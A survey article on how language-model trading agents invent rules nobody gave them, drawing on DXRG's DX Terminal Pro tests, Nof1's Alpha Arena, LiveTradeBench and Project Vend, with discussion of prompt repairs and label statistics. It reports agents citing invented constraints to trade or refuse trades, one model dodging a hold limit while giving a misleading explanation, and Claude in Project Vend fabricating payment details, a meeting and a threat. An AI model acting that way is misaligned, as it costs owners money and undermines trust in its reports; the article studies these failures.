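# Fabricated trading rules in language-model agents that manage money

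## What a fabricated trading rule is

A language-model trading agent is software that describes a market and an account to a large language model, reads the model's reply, and places the trade that the reply specifies. The model is a text generator of the kind used in chatbots. The software around the model, called the harness, calls it every few minutes for days or weeks, and no person approves the individual trades. Developers have run such agents with real money since 2025.

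A fabricated trading rule is one that an agent acts on even though nobody gave it that rule. For example, before selling, an agent may cite a "Rule 7" that appears nowhere in its instructions. Another may decline to buy until a nonexistent waiting period has run out. Nearly all the measurements of fabricated rules come from two papers by DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that studied trading systems it had built and operated itself.

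### One turn of the loop

Trading agents differ widely in design but share a cycle, which *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes based on a survey of 185 studies. The model reasons from market data and stored experience to a candidate action. An execution module turns that action into an order within risk limits, and the market's response becomes input for the next round.

DXRG's system DX Terminal Pro shows the cycle in enough detail to see where an invented rule could enter. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 users each put ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, into an account called a "vault", and an agent traded it against twelve memecoins, tokens that people buy almost purely to speculate. Owners could not choose individual trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues,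 2026) describes two ways they could steer the agent. They could set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write strategy text in ordinary language and give it a priority and an expiry. The sliders and strategy text together make up the mandate.

The harness started a turn about every five minutes. It compiled the owner's current settings into a prompt, along with token prices and volumes, the vault's balances, the limits on order size, the time, and a memory log of the agent's recent actions. The prompt also contained DXRG's standing rules and an order of precedence, with hard constraints at the top, high-priority strategies below them, and the sliders further down. The model, Qwen3-235B, then generated a reasoning trace followed by exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Observing meant making no trade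 and recording why.

The harness then checked that any order was for a permitted token, that the vault held enough, that the order stayed below the owner's maximum, and that the price had not slipped too far. It discarded orders that failed and submitted the rest to an exchange on the Base blockchain, where nobody can reverse a completed swap. The action went into the memory log and the next turn began. Agents that ran continuously went through more than 6,000 turns.

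The harness enforced the mandate's maximum trade size in code, but a slider only changed the text of the prompt. Most of what an owner wanted therefore reached the model as sentences mixed in with DXRG's. A reasoning trace has no built-in mark to show whether the model copied a constraint from the prompt or made it up.

### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated rule is a constraint, threshold, condition or obligation that an agent cites or acts on although no valid instruction, setting or market mechanism contains it. Identifying one requires the whole prompt, because real rules can sound arbitrary enough to be invented. For example, DX Terminal Pro's final prompt told agents to wait eight turns, about 40 minutes, between selling a token and buying it back, and purchases of a newly launched coin had a cap that started at 0.01 ETH and rose every five minutes. An agent that still follows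 a strategy its owner has deleted (a "ghost strategy") is also following a fabricated rule, because the instruction was once genuine but is no longer valid.

Breaking a real rule is close to the opposite of fabricating one. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market with an engine that checks every order against fixed rules. In one case, a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent was trading in a setting based on mainland Chinese shares, with a 10% limit on daily price moves. The stock had closed at $102.30 and now stood at $118.10. In its explanation, the agent noted the 15.4% rise, correctly cited the 10% limit and declared its order compliant. But the order was to sell 900 shares at a price above the permitted maximum of $112.53, and the engine rejected it. Such an engine is much less useful against fabricated rules, because an order that follows an invented rule usually breaks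 no real ones.

An agent can also misread a real rule. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, had agents work in a fictional company's business software under a policy to order only from American vendors. One agent misread the policy and wrote a filter that accepted any vendor whose name contained "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst", although the database had a field for the country. Misreading is harder to distinguish from fabrication when it adds something to the rule. DXRG's prompt discusses an owner who writes "Avoid genesis tokens" (the tokens that existed from the start). If the agent avoids only some of them, it has either misread the instruction or invented an exemption. By the definition, the exemption is fabricated, but two careful labellers could disagree.

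A false belief about prices or holdings can also look like a rule. In the same business software, an agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It asserted that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge location, found none, and concluded that the boards were already gone. The word "must" makes the assertion sound like a policy, but it is a claim about where the boards are. A similar error occurred in DXAP, DXRG's successor system, which lets agents trade perpetuals. These are futures contracts with no expiry date, whose holders normally exchange periodic "funding" payments. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found agents reporting funding income on simulated accounts that paid none. They treat this and fabrication in DX Terminal Pro as one problem of contaminated memory. The two are worth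 separating because a harness can correct a false balance by printing the true one, but it has no true value to print for an obligation that doesn't exist.

The hardest case to classify is a sensible inference from a vague mandate. Suppose an owner writes only "outperform". Barton and colleagues class this as a failure of specification, which the user interface should catch before trading starts. An agent that receives it anyway has to pick tokens and decide when to sell them. If the agent proposes in its reasoning trace to sell at a 15% loss because the owner set no exit point, it is using its judgement to fill a gap. If it writes that the 15% stop-loss rule requires a sale, it is presenting a choice as an obligation. The trade is identical in both cases, so the classification depends entirely on how the model phrased its reasons, which is a weakness in any count that relies on reasoning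 traces.

### Fabricated rules as hallucinations

Language-model researchers usually call this kind of error a hallucination, meaning output that the model's input or the facts do not support. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from text to actions. It defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent can observe in its environment. Invented trading rules belong mostly to the first category, which includes acting on "extrapolated user intentions".

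To measure such errors, Zhang and colleagues paused agents just before a likely mistake, asked a range of models for the next action, and had another model judge the answers. When the instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, GPT-4o hallucinated in about 35% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 20%. This shows that models from different companies fail in the same way when instructions are poor. The figures are little help in estimating how often a current trading agent invents a rule, because the tasks were web, office and coding work, the models are now old, and the judge matched human labels only about three times in four.

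The scheme fits trading imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, meaning actions that lead to an unwanted or failed outcome. But if an agent refuses to buy because of a reserve requirement it invented, and the price halves an hour later, it has saved its owner money even though the rule is fabricated. Their history category has a similar problem. It covers agents that contradict their own record, but an agent that treats a past habit as a binding rule is following its record too closely.

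Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sort the errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication between agents. They write the agent's loop in symbols. Given a user's goal *g* and an initial internal picture of the world *b*₀, the agent first infers an intention,

*I* = Understand(*b*₀, *g*).

At each turn *t* the agent then forms a plan from its current picture and the goal, *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), and turns the plan into an action, *a*ₜ = *E*(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ). The action and the observation that follows it update the memory, which feeds into the next picture, *b*ₜ₊₁. In these terms, a fabricated rule is something present in *I* and absent from *g*, which Lin and colleagues would call a goal-understanding hallucination. Once the rule is in memory, it can also affect *b*, and through *b* every later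 plan, even though it was never in the goal.

Lin and colleagues trace some of these errors to incomplete or ambiguous goals and recommend that agents ask the user for clarification. An agent in DX Terminal Pro could not do this during a turn, because its only actions were buy, sell and observe.

The closest match comes from software engineering. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separate what the people responsible for a program want from the written requirements, and the real world from the assumptions developers make about it. On their account, a hallucinating agent works from a fabricated version of the requirements or assumptions, while the written documents stay unchanged. In one of their examples, an agent invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests, which adds a requirement that nobody intended. An agent that calls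 a nonexistent software interface has instead added a false assumption about the world. The same distinction separates a fabricated trading rule from a false belief about prices or holdings. Krentsel and colleagues also define hallucination by the fabrication itself, whatever the outcome, so the lucky refusal to buy still counts as one.

Krentsel and colleagues argue from examples and measure nothing about trading. Their definition also differs from the one above on one point. If an owner would have welcomed a cash reserve but never asked for one, they would not call the reserve a hallucination, because the owner's intent supports it. Under the definition above, which is based on the written record, the reserve is fabricated because no instruction contains it. The written record is the more practical standard because a researcher can check a log against a prompt, while intent, as Krentsel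 and colleagues point out, has no authoritative written form. However, researchers who use this standard will label some rules as fabricated that would not have bothered the owner.

### An invented cash reserve

The following case is an illustration, but DXRG prohibited the motive in it. The final DX Terminal Pro prompt lists "buffer rebuild" among the reasons for trading that agents must not invent.

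A vault holds 1 ETH worth of a single token and almost no cash. The owner has set trading activity high and has written nothing about reserves. The model's reasoning trace includes the claim that the vault must rebuild its cash reserve, and the model sells the token. The harness confirms that the token is permitted, the balance is sufficient, and the order is within the size and price limits, and the sale settles. Forty minutes later, the prompt shows a large cash balance and a high activity setting, and the model buys the same token back.

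Each swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%, of which 2.0% was a protocol fee and 0.3% went to the exchange's liquidity pool. A swap therefore leaves 0.977 of the money, and *n* round trips leave 0.977²ⁿ. With prices unchanged, one round trip leaves about 95.5% of the money and ten leave about 63%. At about one round trip every 40 minutes, ten take less than a day. The price would have to fall by about 4.5% between the sale and the repurchase for the owner to end a round trip with as many tokens as before. The loss applies only to the money traded, so if the agent sells a fifth of the holding each time, a round trip costs about 0.9% of the vault.

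### Rules that cause trades and rules that prevent them

The same invented reserve can also stop a trade. Suppose the vault holds 0.2 ETH in cash and the owner's strategy is to buy a certain token if it drops by 10%. The token drops, but the agent writes in its trace that the 0.2 ETH is a reserve it can't spend, and it observes instead of buying. This time the vault pays no fee and no transaction appears on the blockchain. Any loss is a gain the owner missed, and estimating it means working out what the agent would have done without the rule.

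A refusal to trade based on an invented rule is hard to find because it looks from outside like any other turn without a trade. Such turns were the norm in DX Terminal Pro, which made 7.5 million calls to its model and recorded roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or about one for every 25 calls. The order checks do not catch these refusals because there is no order to check.

DXRG's own safeguard also encouraged agents to observe rather than trade. The final prompt banned invented rules in general, but it also told agents to observe if they could not justify an action from the exact text of the prompt or an active strategy. This fallback was a reasonable way to limit invented reasons to trade, but it did not correct an agent that invented a reason to wait, because that agent was already observing. In their September paper, Barton and colleagues give separate fabrication figures for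 trades and observations. Counting fabrications only in trades would have left out every invented rule that prevented a trade.

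## 2025: first real-money trials of trading agents

Until 2025, researchers judged trading agents mainly by backtests, in which a model makes decisions on historical market data and the researcher calculates what they would have earned. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, call this the mainstream approach, with artificial market simulators as an alternative. Some results looked promising. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, says that language models forecast price movements well from news headlines. He illustrates this with portfolio values from 2022 to 2024, including a curve that assumes no trading costs.

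The usual objection to backtests is hindsight. If someone asks a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data already covers what happened that month (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), which casts doubt on the profits. Backtests also rarely exposed invented rules, but that has more to do with how short and cheap the tests were, and how researchers scored them, than with hindsight.

An agent that makes one decision a day for 50 days has 50 chances to invent a rule and few to repeat it. The continuously active agents in DX Terminal Pro had more than 6,000 such chances. Repetition matters because, as Barton and colleagues point out, a trading agent that makes up an allocation rule can pay fees on every turn while its memory reinforces the error, whereas a coding agent that makes up a function name fails a test.

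Tests often left out those fees. Yu and colleagues built LiveTradeBench on live prices to rule out hindsight, but they omitted transaction fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. An agent in such a test can sell a holding to rebuild an imaginary reserve and buy it back at the same price without losing money, unlike in DX Terminal Pro.

Scoring agents by profit hides fabricated rules, even when fees are included. On October 10, 2025, US shares fell sharply and most LiveTradeBench agents moved into cash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already held a relatively large cash position, lost the least. Its score would have been the same if it had held that cash to meet a reserve requirement it had made up.

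### Alpha Arena

In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the startup Nof1, agents paid real fees and traded over thousands of consecutive turns. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ended on November 3, 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. Two of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-Max) and four were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4). All six had the same system prompt (standing instructions), the same template for market and account data, and the goal of maximizing profit. No person intervened in the trading.

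The harness called each model every two to three minutes, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 times over a season of about 17 days. On each turn a model could open a position that gained if the price rose, open one that gained if it fell, hold, or close. For each new position, it had to supply a short justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. The plan contained a profit target, a stop-loss and an "invalidation condition" (a signal that would void the trade).

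In Alpha Arena, the models had no record of their past actions, but the harness printed the exit plan for each open position back into the prompt. A fabricated rule in a reasoning trace would disappear after one turn unless the model had written it into a plan. This makes Alpha Arena a weak test of how fabricated rules persist, even though it ran for many turns.

The models were allowed to write their own exit plans, so following one was not fabricating a rule. In an example from Nof1, Claude bought bitcoin at about $108,000 with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. It kept to the plan through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price reached the target and the position closed automatically.

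The final trace of that trade also shows how hard it is to recognize an invented rule from outside. Claude wrote that its "limited capital reserves" of $4,304 "dictate a strategic hold pattern". But it had opened the whole bitcoin position with only about $3,300 of its own money by using leverage, which allows a position larger than the cash behind it. Three of the six coins were still free to trade, so the account data did not force it to hold. However, Nof1 had adjusted its instructions to encourage fewer and larger positions, so Claude may have been restating a real preference in stronger terms. Nof1 published the market and account prompts but kept the system prompt private, so an outside reader can't tell whether the rule was invented.

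### What the models misread

Nof1's most useful evidence on misreading comes largely from early prompts and test runs before the contest. One early prompt listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the data as oldest to newest, even when notes stated the order, which makes a rising price look like a falling one. Nof1 reversed the list, which fixed the immediate error. The error concerned the market rather than a trading rule, but it shows that an explicit statement in the prompt did not reliably override a model's default assumption.

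The early prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. Some models made the right assumption and others became indecisive, until Nof1 defined the terms. Nof1 concludes that a reliable agent should adopt a clear assumption and proceed. This is sensible for a system that must act every three minutes, but it works only if the agent keeps labelling its assumptions as assumptions. Otherwise, the agent can turn a guess that some cash is unavailable into an invented restriction.

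The models' trouble with their own exit plans comes closer to rule fabrication. GPT-5 later questioned its own phrase "EMA20 reclaim" (a price moving back above a 20-period average) and was unsure how to apply it. A small Qwen3 model bought at 4,463.7 and wrote a plan to take a 0.5% profit at 4,477.47. That price was only 0.3% above its entry; a 0.5% gain would have been about 4,486. The rule was real, but the model had no way to establish which value it had meant. It noticed the mismatch, hesitated, and held instead of taking the profit.

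Nof1 also tried a version of the harness that allowed at most three consecutive holds. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then used a "set trading plan" action to break the sequence, gave a neutral one-line explanation, and went back to holding. Although the model evaded a real rule, the case matters for counting invented ones because the displayed explanation differed from the internal reasoning. A researcher who read only the explanation would have missed why the model used that action.

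In early runs, trading costs dominated the results because agents took quick, small gains that fees erased. Nof1 responded by requiring exit plans, encouraging larger positions, introducing leverage and tying position size to confidence. It did not report the reasons agents gave for the excess trades, so agents may have made some because of rules they had invented and others because they miscalculated the fees.

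Nof1 acknowledges small samples, a short season and possible bias from the prompt. Its findings show that several models made such misreadings, which backtests had not shown, but it does not report how often they occurred.

### One prompt, 158 trades or 1,418

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four of the six models finished the first season with a loss, and that GPT-5 lost 63% of its money. Nof1 then ran a second round, season 1.5, on US technology stocks. Eight models entered four two-week competitions, with $10,000 per model in each. The conditions varied. In one competition, for example, the models could see how their rivals were doing, and another involved high leverage.

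According to ThinkAdvisor, the models together lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports Nof1's announcement that Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions. If both accounts are right, Grok 4.20 had four of the six profitable results.

The trade counts are more relevant to invented rules. In the competition where models had information on their rivals' performance, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. The prompt evidently didn't specify how often to trade, so each model set its own pace. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falling ones, and Qwen would use high leverage.

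The ninefold spread in trade counts could reflect the models' judgment or rules they invented, and the counts alone can't show which. Qwen may have seen more opportunities, or it may have cited a duty to trade that nobody had imposed. Grok may have waited because it saw nothing worth buying or because it believed in a waiting period. Since the model with few trades also made the most money, an invented waiting period would have passed for good discipline in a ranking by profit. Ross, in *Zero alpha*, describes the contest's basic idea as seeing which model makes the most profit, which gives its organizers little reason to look for invented rules that happened to be profitable.

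### Invented conditions outside the contest

Few other trials from 2025 clearly show an agent that handled money acting on a condition nobody had set. The best documented is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent's real instructions included some limits. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and advice not to order far more stock than the inventory could hold, about 30 of each product.

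The agent also relied on arrangements that didn't exist. Tech.co's *Anthropic AI Claude Pretended It Was Human During Experiment* reports that the agent made up a Venmo address when accepting a payment. It also made up a conversation with a person about restocking. When that person pointed out that the conversation had never happened, the agent threatened to replace them and insisted it had attended a contract signing, which was also imaginary.

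A customer who used the false payment address would have sent money to the wrong place. The imaginary contract is closer to a fabricated rule because it could create obligations. Later, after claiming for a time to be human, the agent attributed its behaviour to an April Fool's prank and, as The Decoder reports, supported this with a made-up security meeting. This invented explanation gave it a reason to stop misbehaving, and it went back to normal.

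The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a milder case, in which the money was simulated. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude-based agent how he thought about risk, entry signals and position sizes. In late 2025 he let it trade a $100,000 account. The agent kept drifting towards large, stable companies, and he had to override it repeatedly to get the riskier trades he wanted.

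The newspaper attributes this to training on large amounts of cautious financial advice. This is plausible, but the article describes no test of it. It also does not say whether the agent claimed that a rule required caution, which would be fabrication, or simply chose safer shares.

### Labelling what an agent cites

Unlike the contests, LiveTradeBench examined reasoning traces systematically. Yu and colleagues had agents based on 21 models manage simulated portfolios for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. One set of tests covered 15 US stocks and exchange-traded funds plus cash, and another covered ten markets on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The agents saw live prices, news summaries and their own holdings, and had a memory of recent observations. They replied with the percentage of the portfolio to put in each asset.

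To find out whether the agents were merely guessing, Yu and colleagues replaced each day's holdings with those from *k* days earlier and recalculated the return. They defined the difference as

Δₖ = CR⁽ᵏ⁾ − CR⁽⁰⁾,

where CR⁽ᵏ⁾ is the cumulative return with the delayed holdings and CR⁽⁰⁾ the return with the original ones. A negative value means that old decisions did worse than fresh ones. Returns on Polymarket fell by about 2% as the delay grew. In stocks the effect was weaker, and a two-day delay even improved returns slightly. The Polymarket result suggests that agents responded to current information. It doesn't exclude invented rules, because an agent with an imaginary duty to raise cash whenever prices fall would also be responding to current information.

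Yu and colleagues then had a second language model label each day's reasoning trace by whether it referred to the portfolio's position, price history or news. One trace could receive several labels. News was the most common label, followed by price history, and the portfolio's position was noticeably less common than either.

This method could process far more traces than people could read, but its labels recorded only what a reason was about, not whether it was true. An agent that correctly wrote that it had 20% in cash would get the same label as one that wrote that it must keep 20% in cash when nobody had asked it to, because both traces refer to the portfolio's position. Llama 4 Scout persistently held more than 20% of its portfolio in cash, which Yu and colleagues interpret as caution. A label for nonexistent requirements could have tested that interpretation.

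### A market with play money

DXRG's 2025 work was larger in scale than the other trials. Before handling real ETH, the lab ran DX Terminal, a simulated memecoin economy. Webull's *DX Terminal Launches a Retro-Futurist Simulation Where AI Traders Rule the Markets* describes a week-long game set in an alternative version of the late 1980s and 1990s, in which each real day covered two years. Players guided AI traders that competed for an in-game currency called WEBCOIN.

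Barton and colleagues report that 3,500 people took part with 36,651 agents, which made 2.07 million simulated trades (about 56 per agent) and created 5,777 tokens. A few of the new tokens drew most of the attention, and most were never traded much. The laboratory learned how people steer agents, how agents crowd into the same tokens, and how much logging a large market of agents requires.

Barton and colleagues say they do not treat the simulation as evidence that agents could trade reliably, because the currency had no value outside the game. When an agent sold to satisfy an invented rule, its player lost only a place in the rankings, and so had less reason to read the trace and complain. DXRG logged more than 40 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of model text, but the paper gives no figure for how many of the rules cited in that text were invented.

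### The missing count

None of these trials reported how often an agent cited a rule that did not exist. To count fabricated rules, a labeller would have had to check every cited rule against the matching prompt, for turns with and without a trade. Alpha Arena had much of this material, and its public traces would have made a good sample if Nof1 had released the system prompt with them. LiveTradeBench had an automatic labeller that could have checked the rules if given a different question. DXRG produced a figure for fabricated rules in early 2026, while testing prompts for DX Terminal Pro.

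## Early 2026: fabricated rules found, counted and reduced before launch

Before DX Terminal Pro accepted real money, DXRG tested its agents for about three weeks and revised the prompt 24 times. Barton and colleagues found that 57% of the agents' sell decisions in the test population cited an invented rule. The share was 3% after a group of prompt edits. These figures are the main evidence that developers can reduce fabricated trading rules by rewriting a prompt, but the strength of that evidence depends on how DXRG ran the tests and counted the rules.

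### Multi-turn runs and replays

DXRG used two kinds of test. In the first, a multi-turn run, typically about 2,000 agents traded in a test environment for many turns, so each built up its own holdings and memory log. The agents shared a prompt template but had different slider settings and strategy texts. DXRG generated many of these configurations at random and added strategies like those users had written in earlier runs.

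In a replay, DXRG ran a new version of the prompt on one of 3,000 saved situations, with the original market data, portfolio, strategies and slider settings. Only the prompt had changed, so a different decision had to come from the new wording or from chance, since the model picks its words partly at random. DXRG took 60 samples at each slider level, which averaged out some of the randomness and showed whether the sliders still worked.

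A replay freezes the memory log, so it can't show how an agent turns an invented rule into a habit by repeating it. Multi-turn runs can show this, but two runs diverge as soon as their agents trade differently, which makes the effect of a prompt change harder to isolate. Sixty samples are also too few to estimate how often rare events happen. In one version from the middle of the series, the more active agents traded on roughly one turn in ten. Sixty samples would then contain about six trades, only some of them sales, and the 95% confidence interval for the trade rate would run from about 5% to 20%.

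In each round of testing, DXRG ran a version of the prompt, read the reasoning traces, and compared the agents' behaviour with earlier results. It then traced each failure to a particular feature of the prompt or harness, changed that feature, and measured again on the same population of situations. Most changes were small, such as moving a sentence, deleting a number, shortening the memory log, or adding a line that appeared only for certain slider settings. Results are clearest when only one thing changes, as when DXRG moved a single sentence about fees and agents began citing fees far more often. The repair for invented rules, however, involved several changes.

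### How DXRG counted invented rules

DXRG had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label a sample of 4,900 reasoning traces for what drove a trade, a decision to observe, or the size of an order. The labels did not influence the agents' trading.

Barton and colleagues checked the labels against account figures such as the trade rate, the share of ETH invested, and the ratio of buys to sells in an agent's first 30 turns. These figures can confirm that agents changed their behaviour, but not that a cited rule was invented, because the account doesn't record the reason for a sale.

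The 57% covers only decisions to sell. Barton and colleagues give no pre-launch figure for purchases or observations. They also don't say how many of the 4,900 traces were sales or how many came from each version of the prompt. The missing sample sizes are a minor problem because the fall is so large. Even with only 100 sales in each group, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 47–66% before the repair and 1–8% after it.

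A more serious problem is that Barton and colleagues don't say whether the labeller saw the prompt behind each reasoning trace it classified. It needed the prompt to tell invented rules from real ones.

### "Rule A" and other inventions

Barton and colleagues quote two invented rules from the traces: "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". The other known examples come from the final prompt, which lists motives that agents must not invent:

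- "zero-balance requirement"
- "mandatory redeployment"
- "ETH generation"
- "buffer rebuild"
- "redeployment compliance"
- "idle ETH urgency"

DXRG presumably wrote this list in response to its agents' behavior, but Barton and colleagues do not report how often each motive appeared in a trace, or whether every one did.

Most of the listed motives concern cash, and some conflict. "Buffer rebuild" and "ETH generation" are reasons to sell tokens for cash. "Mandatory redeployment" and "idle ETH urgency" are reasons to spend cash as soon as the vault has any. An agent that accepted both kinds of reason could keep selling and rebuying.

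The prompt does not define "zero-balance requirement". It may mean an imagined duty to hold none of a certain token, since the same prompt tells agents not to sell merely to comply with a buy-only strategy. An owner's instruction to "only buy X" restricts future purchases, but an agent that already holds Y could misread it as an order to sell Y.

Some invented rules may have copied the form of real text. The final prompt contains a "Decision hierarchy" with five numbered items, and the second covers high-priority strategies that call for an immediate or triggered trade. If an earlier version had a similar list, an agent that wrote "Hierarchy rule #2" may have been citing a real item and adding a demand that the item didn't contain. This is an inference, because DXRG has not published the earlier versions. If it is right, a labeller would have had to check that the item existed and then judge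 whether it supported the sale. "Rule A" is easier to label, because the published parts of the final prompt contain no lettered rules and mention "Rule A" only to forbid it.

### The edits before the fall to 3%

Barton and colleagues credit the improvement to three edits. DXRG removed law-like wording from the prompt, stated that past decisions were context and not precedent, and prohibited invented thresholds and named rules.

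The last two edits led to a final prompt that tells agents to follow only rules written explicitly in it and not to invent numeric thresholds, named rules or formulas. It also describes the record of previous decisions as "what you DID, not what you SHOULD do". Barton and colleagues give no example of the law-like wording that DXRG removed. Some remained in the final prompt, which has a line beginning with "RULE:" and calls one type of strategy instruction a "Hold rule".

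The final prompt also required agents to justify each trade. Before trading, an agent had to ask itself four questions:

1. Do all high-priority restrictions permit the trade?
2. If it is a sale, is the reason valid?
3. Would the trade reverse a recent one in the same token without a new trigger?
4. Can the agent cite the exact text of an active strategy, or an exact trigger in the prompt?

If the trade failed any of these checks, the agent had to observe. Barton and colleagues do not list this requirement among the three edits or say when DXRG added it, so it may have come after the fall to 3%. The model performed the checks in its own reasoning, and Barton and colleagues mention no check in the harness that compared an agent's citation with the prompt.

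The prompt also stated which reasons for selling were acceptable:

| Reason for selling | Status in the final prompt |
|---|---|
| The price has hit a stop-loss | Valid |
| The position has reached its profit target | Valid |
| The reason for holding the token no longer applies ("thesis broken") | Valid |
| An owner's strategy calls for the sale | Valid |
| A better opportunity has appeared ("rotation") | Valid only if it justifies the cost of the round trip, the agent sells its weakest position, and it has not rotated recently |
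| To raise ETH, or to buy the same token again | Invalid |
| To stay in compliance with a buy-only strategy | Invalid |
| To restore a buffer, a reserve or "dry powder" (cash kept for later purchases) | Invalid |
| To raise buying power for a restriction | Invalid |

The prompt forbids invented thresholds, but it lists a stop-loss as a valid reason to sell without specifying who must have set it, so an agent could still sell at a limit it chose itself. "Thesis broken", another valid reason, is even broader because an agent can say this about almost any token whose price has fallen.

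### Fewer invented rules, or fewer mentions of them

DXRG reports only the combined effect of its three edits. Barton and colleagues attribute the fall in their conclusion to the change in how the prompt described past reasoning, but their table of failures lists all three edits. A developer who copies only the prohibition may therefore be copying an edit that had no effect.

An agent could also stop citing a rule but still make the same trade. Instead of writing that a reserve rule required a sale, it could write that its thesis was broken. The labeller would count one fewer invented rule, but the owner would still pay the same fee.

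DXRG's successor system, DXAP, provides some evidence that a developer can change what an agent writes without changing its trades. In their September paper, Barton and colleagues describe a prompt that required agents to calculate their "liquidation distance", which is how far the price can move before the exchange forcibly closes a leveraged position, before opening a position. Agents stated the distance on 45.0% of the turns on which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as agents that did not. Their positions also ended in liquidation more often, at 5.8% against 1.2%. The comparison with fabricated rules is loose, because this prompt required a statement rather than forbidding one.

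Counting only sales can also make invented rules seem rarer when agents invent them just as often. For example, agents might make 100 sales under the old prompt, 57 of which cite invented rules. The new prompt might turn 56 of those 57 sales into observations, each citing an invented rule as the reason to wait. The measured share would fall from 57% to about 2%, or one of the remaining 44 sales, although the agents would still have cited invented rules in 57 of 100 decisions.

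Barton and colleagues later adopted research rules that cover both difficulties. Under one rule, any analysis restricted to the trades that agents chose to make is purely descriptive, because the change being tested can affect which trades occur. Under another, agents' text never justifies adopting a change, and the evidence must come from reconstructed trades. The fall from 57% to 3% would not meet that standard. The paper also reports a large change in what agents did with their money, with invested capital rising from 42.9% to 78.0%, but DXRG links that rise to a different repair, which concerned a token payout.

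### Could labelling errors explain the fall?

Barton and colleagues report no human check of the labels. The statistics for dealing with an imperfect labeller are well established, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt them to language models. Let θ be the true share of sales that cite an invented rule. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the labeller flags such a sale, and *q*₀ the probability that it correctly passes a sale with no invented rule. The expected share of flagged sales is then

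*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for the true share gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The raw share *p* is too high when true cases are rare, because false alarms then outnumber missed cases, and too low when true cases are common.

Barton and colleagues publish neither *q*₁ nor *q*₀, but their two results limit both. If a labeller does better than chance, the share it flags, *p*, lies between its false-alarm rate, 1 − *q*₀, and its detection rate, *q*₁. The labeller flagged 57% of sales before the repair and 3% after it, so its detection rate was at least 57% before the repair and its false-alarm rate was at most 3% after it. If both rates stayed the same throughout, the formula gives a true share of at least 56% before the repair and at most about 5% after it, so constant labelling errors cannot explain the fall.

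However, the labeller's error rates may have changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this kind of correction works only if those rates remain stable between the examples used to measure them and the examples the labeller then judges. DXRG's repair told agents not to name invented rules, and a name such as "Rule A" is probably the easiest sign for a labeller to spot. If the labeller caught 95% of invented rules before the repair and only 10% afterwards, with no false alarms, the true share would have fallen from 60% to 30%. Such a steep drop in the labeller's detection rate seems unlikely, though. If it still caught half of the invented rules after the repair, the true share would be 6%, a very large improvement.

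The labeller's overall accuracy would not have shown whether it could detect invented rules. If 3% of sales cite an invented rule, a labeller that never flags anything is right 97% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about automated judges in general. It also shows that adding automated labels doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small human-checked sample.

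Such a sample does not need to be large. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a labeller correctly labels 90% of true cases and 70% of the others, and about 200 human-labelled examples are enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. DXRG would have needed one sample from before the repair and another from after it, since the edits could have changed the labeller's error rates. The two samples would have been a modest addition to the 4,900 automated labels. A check was also worth making because the automated judge in MIRAGE-Bench had often disagreed with human labels.

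### Single edits in a board game

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, measured how individual prompt edits affected invented rules in a simple board game rather than in trading. The models read records of the game and chose which safeguards to add to the software around a game-playing agent. One safeguard blocked violations of a "special rule". No such violation could occur in the main experiments, so a model that chose this safeguard had invented the need for it. Code checked every case exactly, which avoided unreliable labels.

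Five models each made 12 attempts in each condition. When the records contained a real violation, the models chose the safeguard in all 60 attempts. When every move was legal and the records had no notable pattern, they never chose it. When every move was legal but some squares happened to repeat, they chose it in 15 of 60 attempts. One explanation they gave was that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule.

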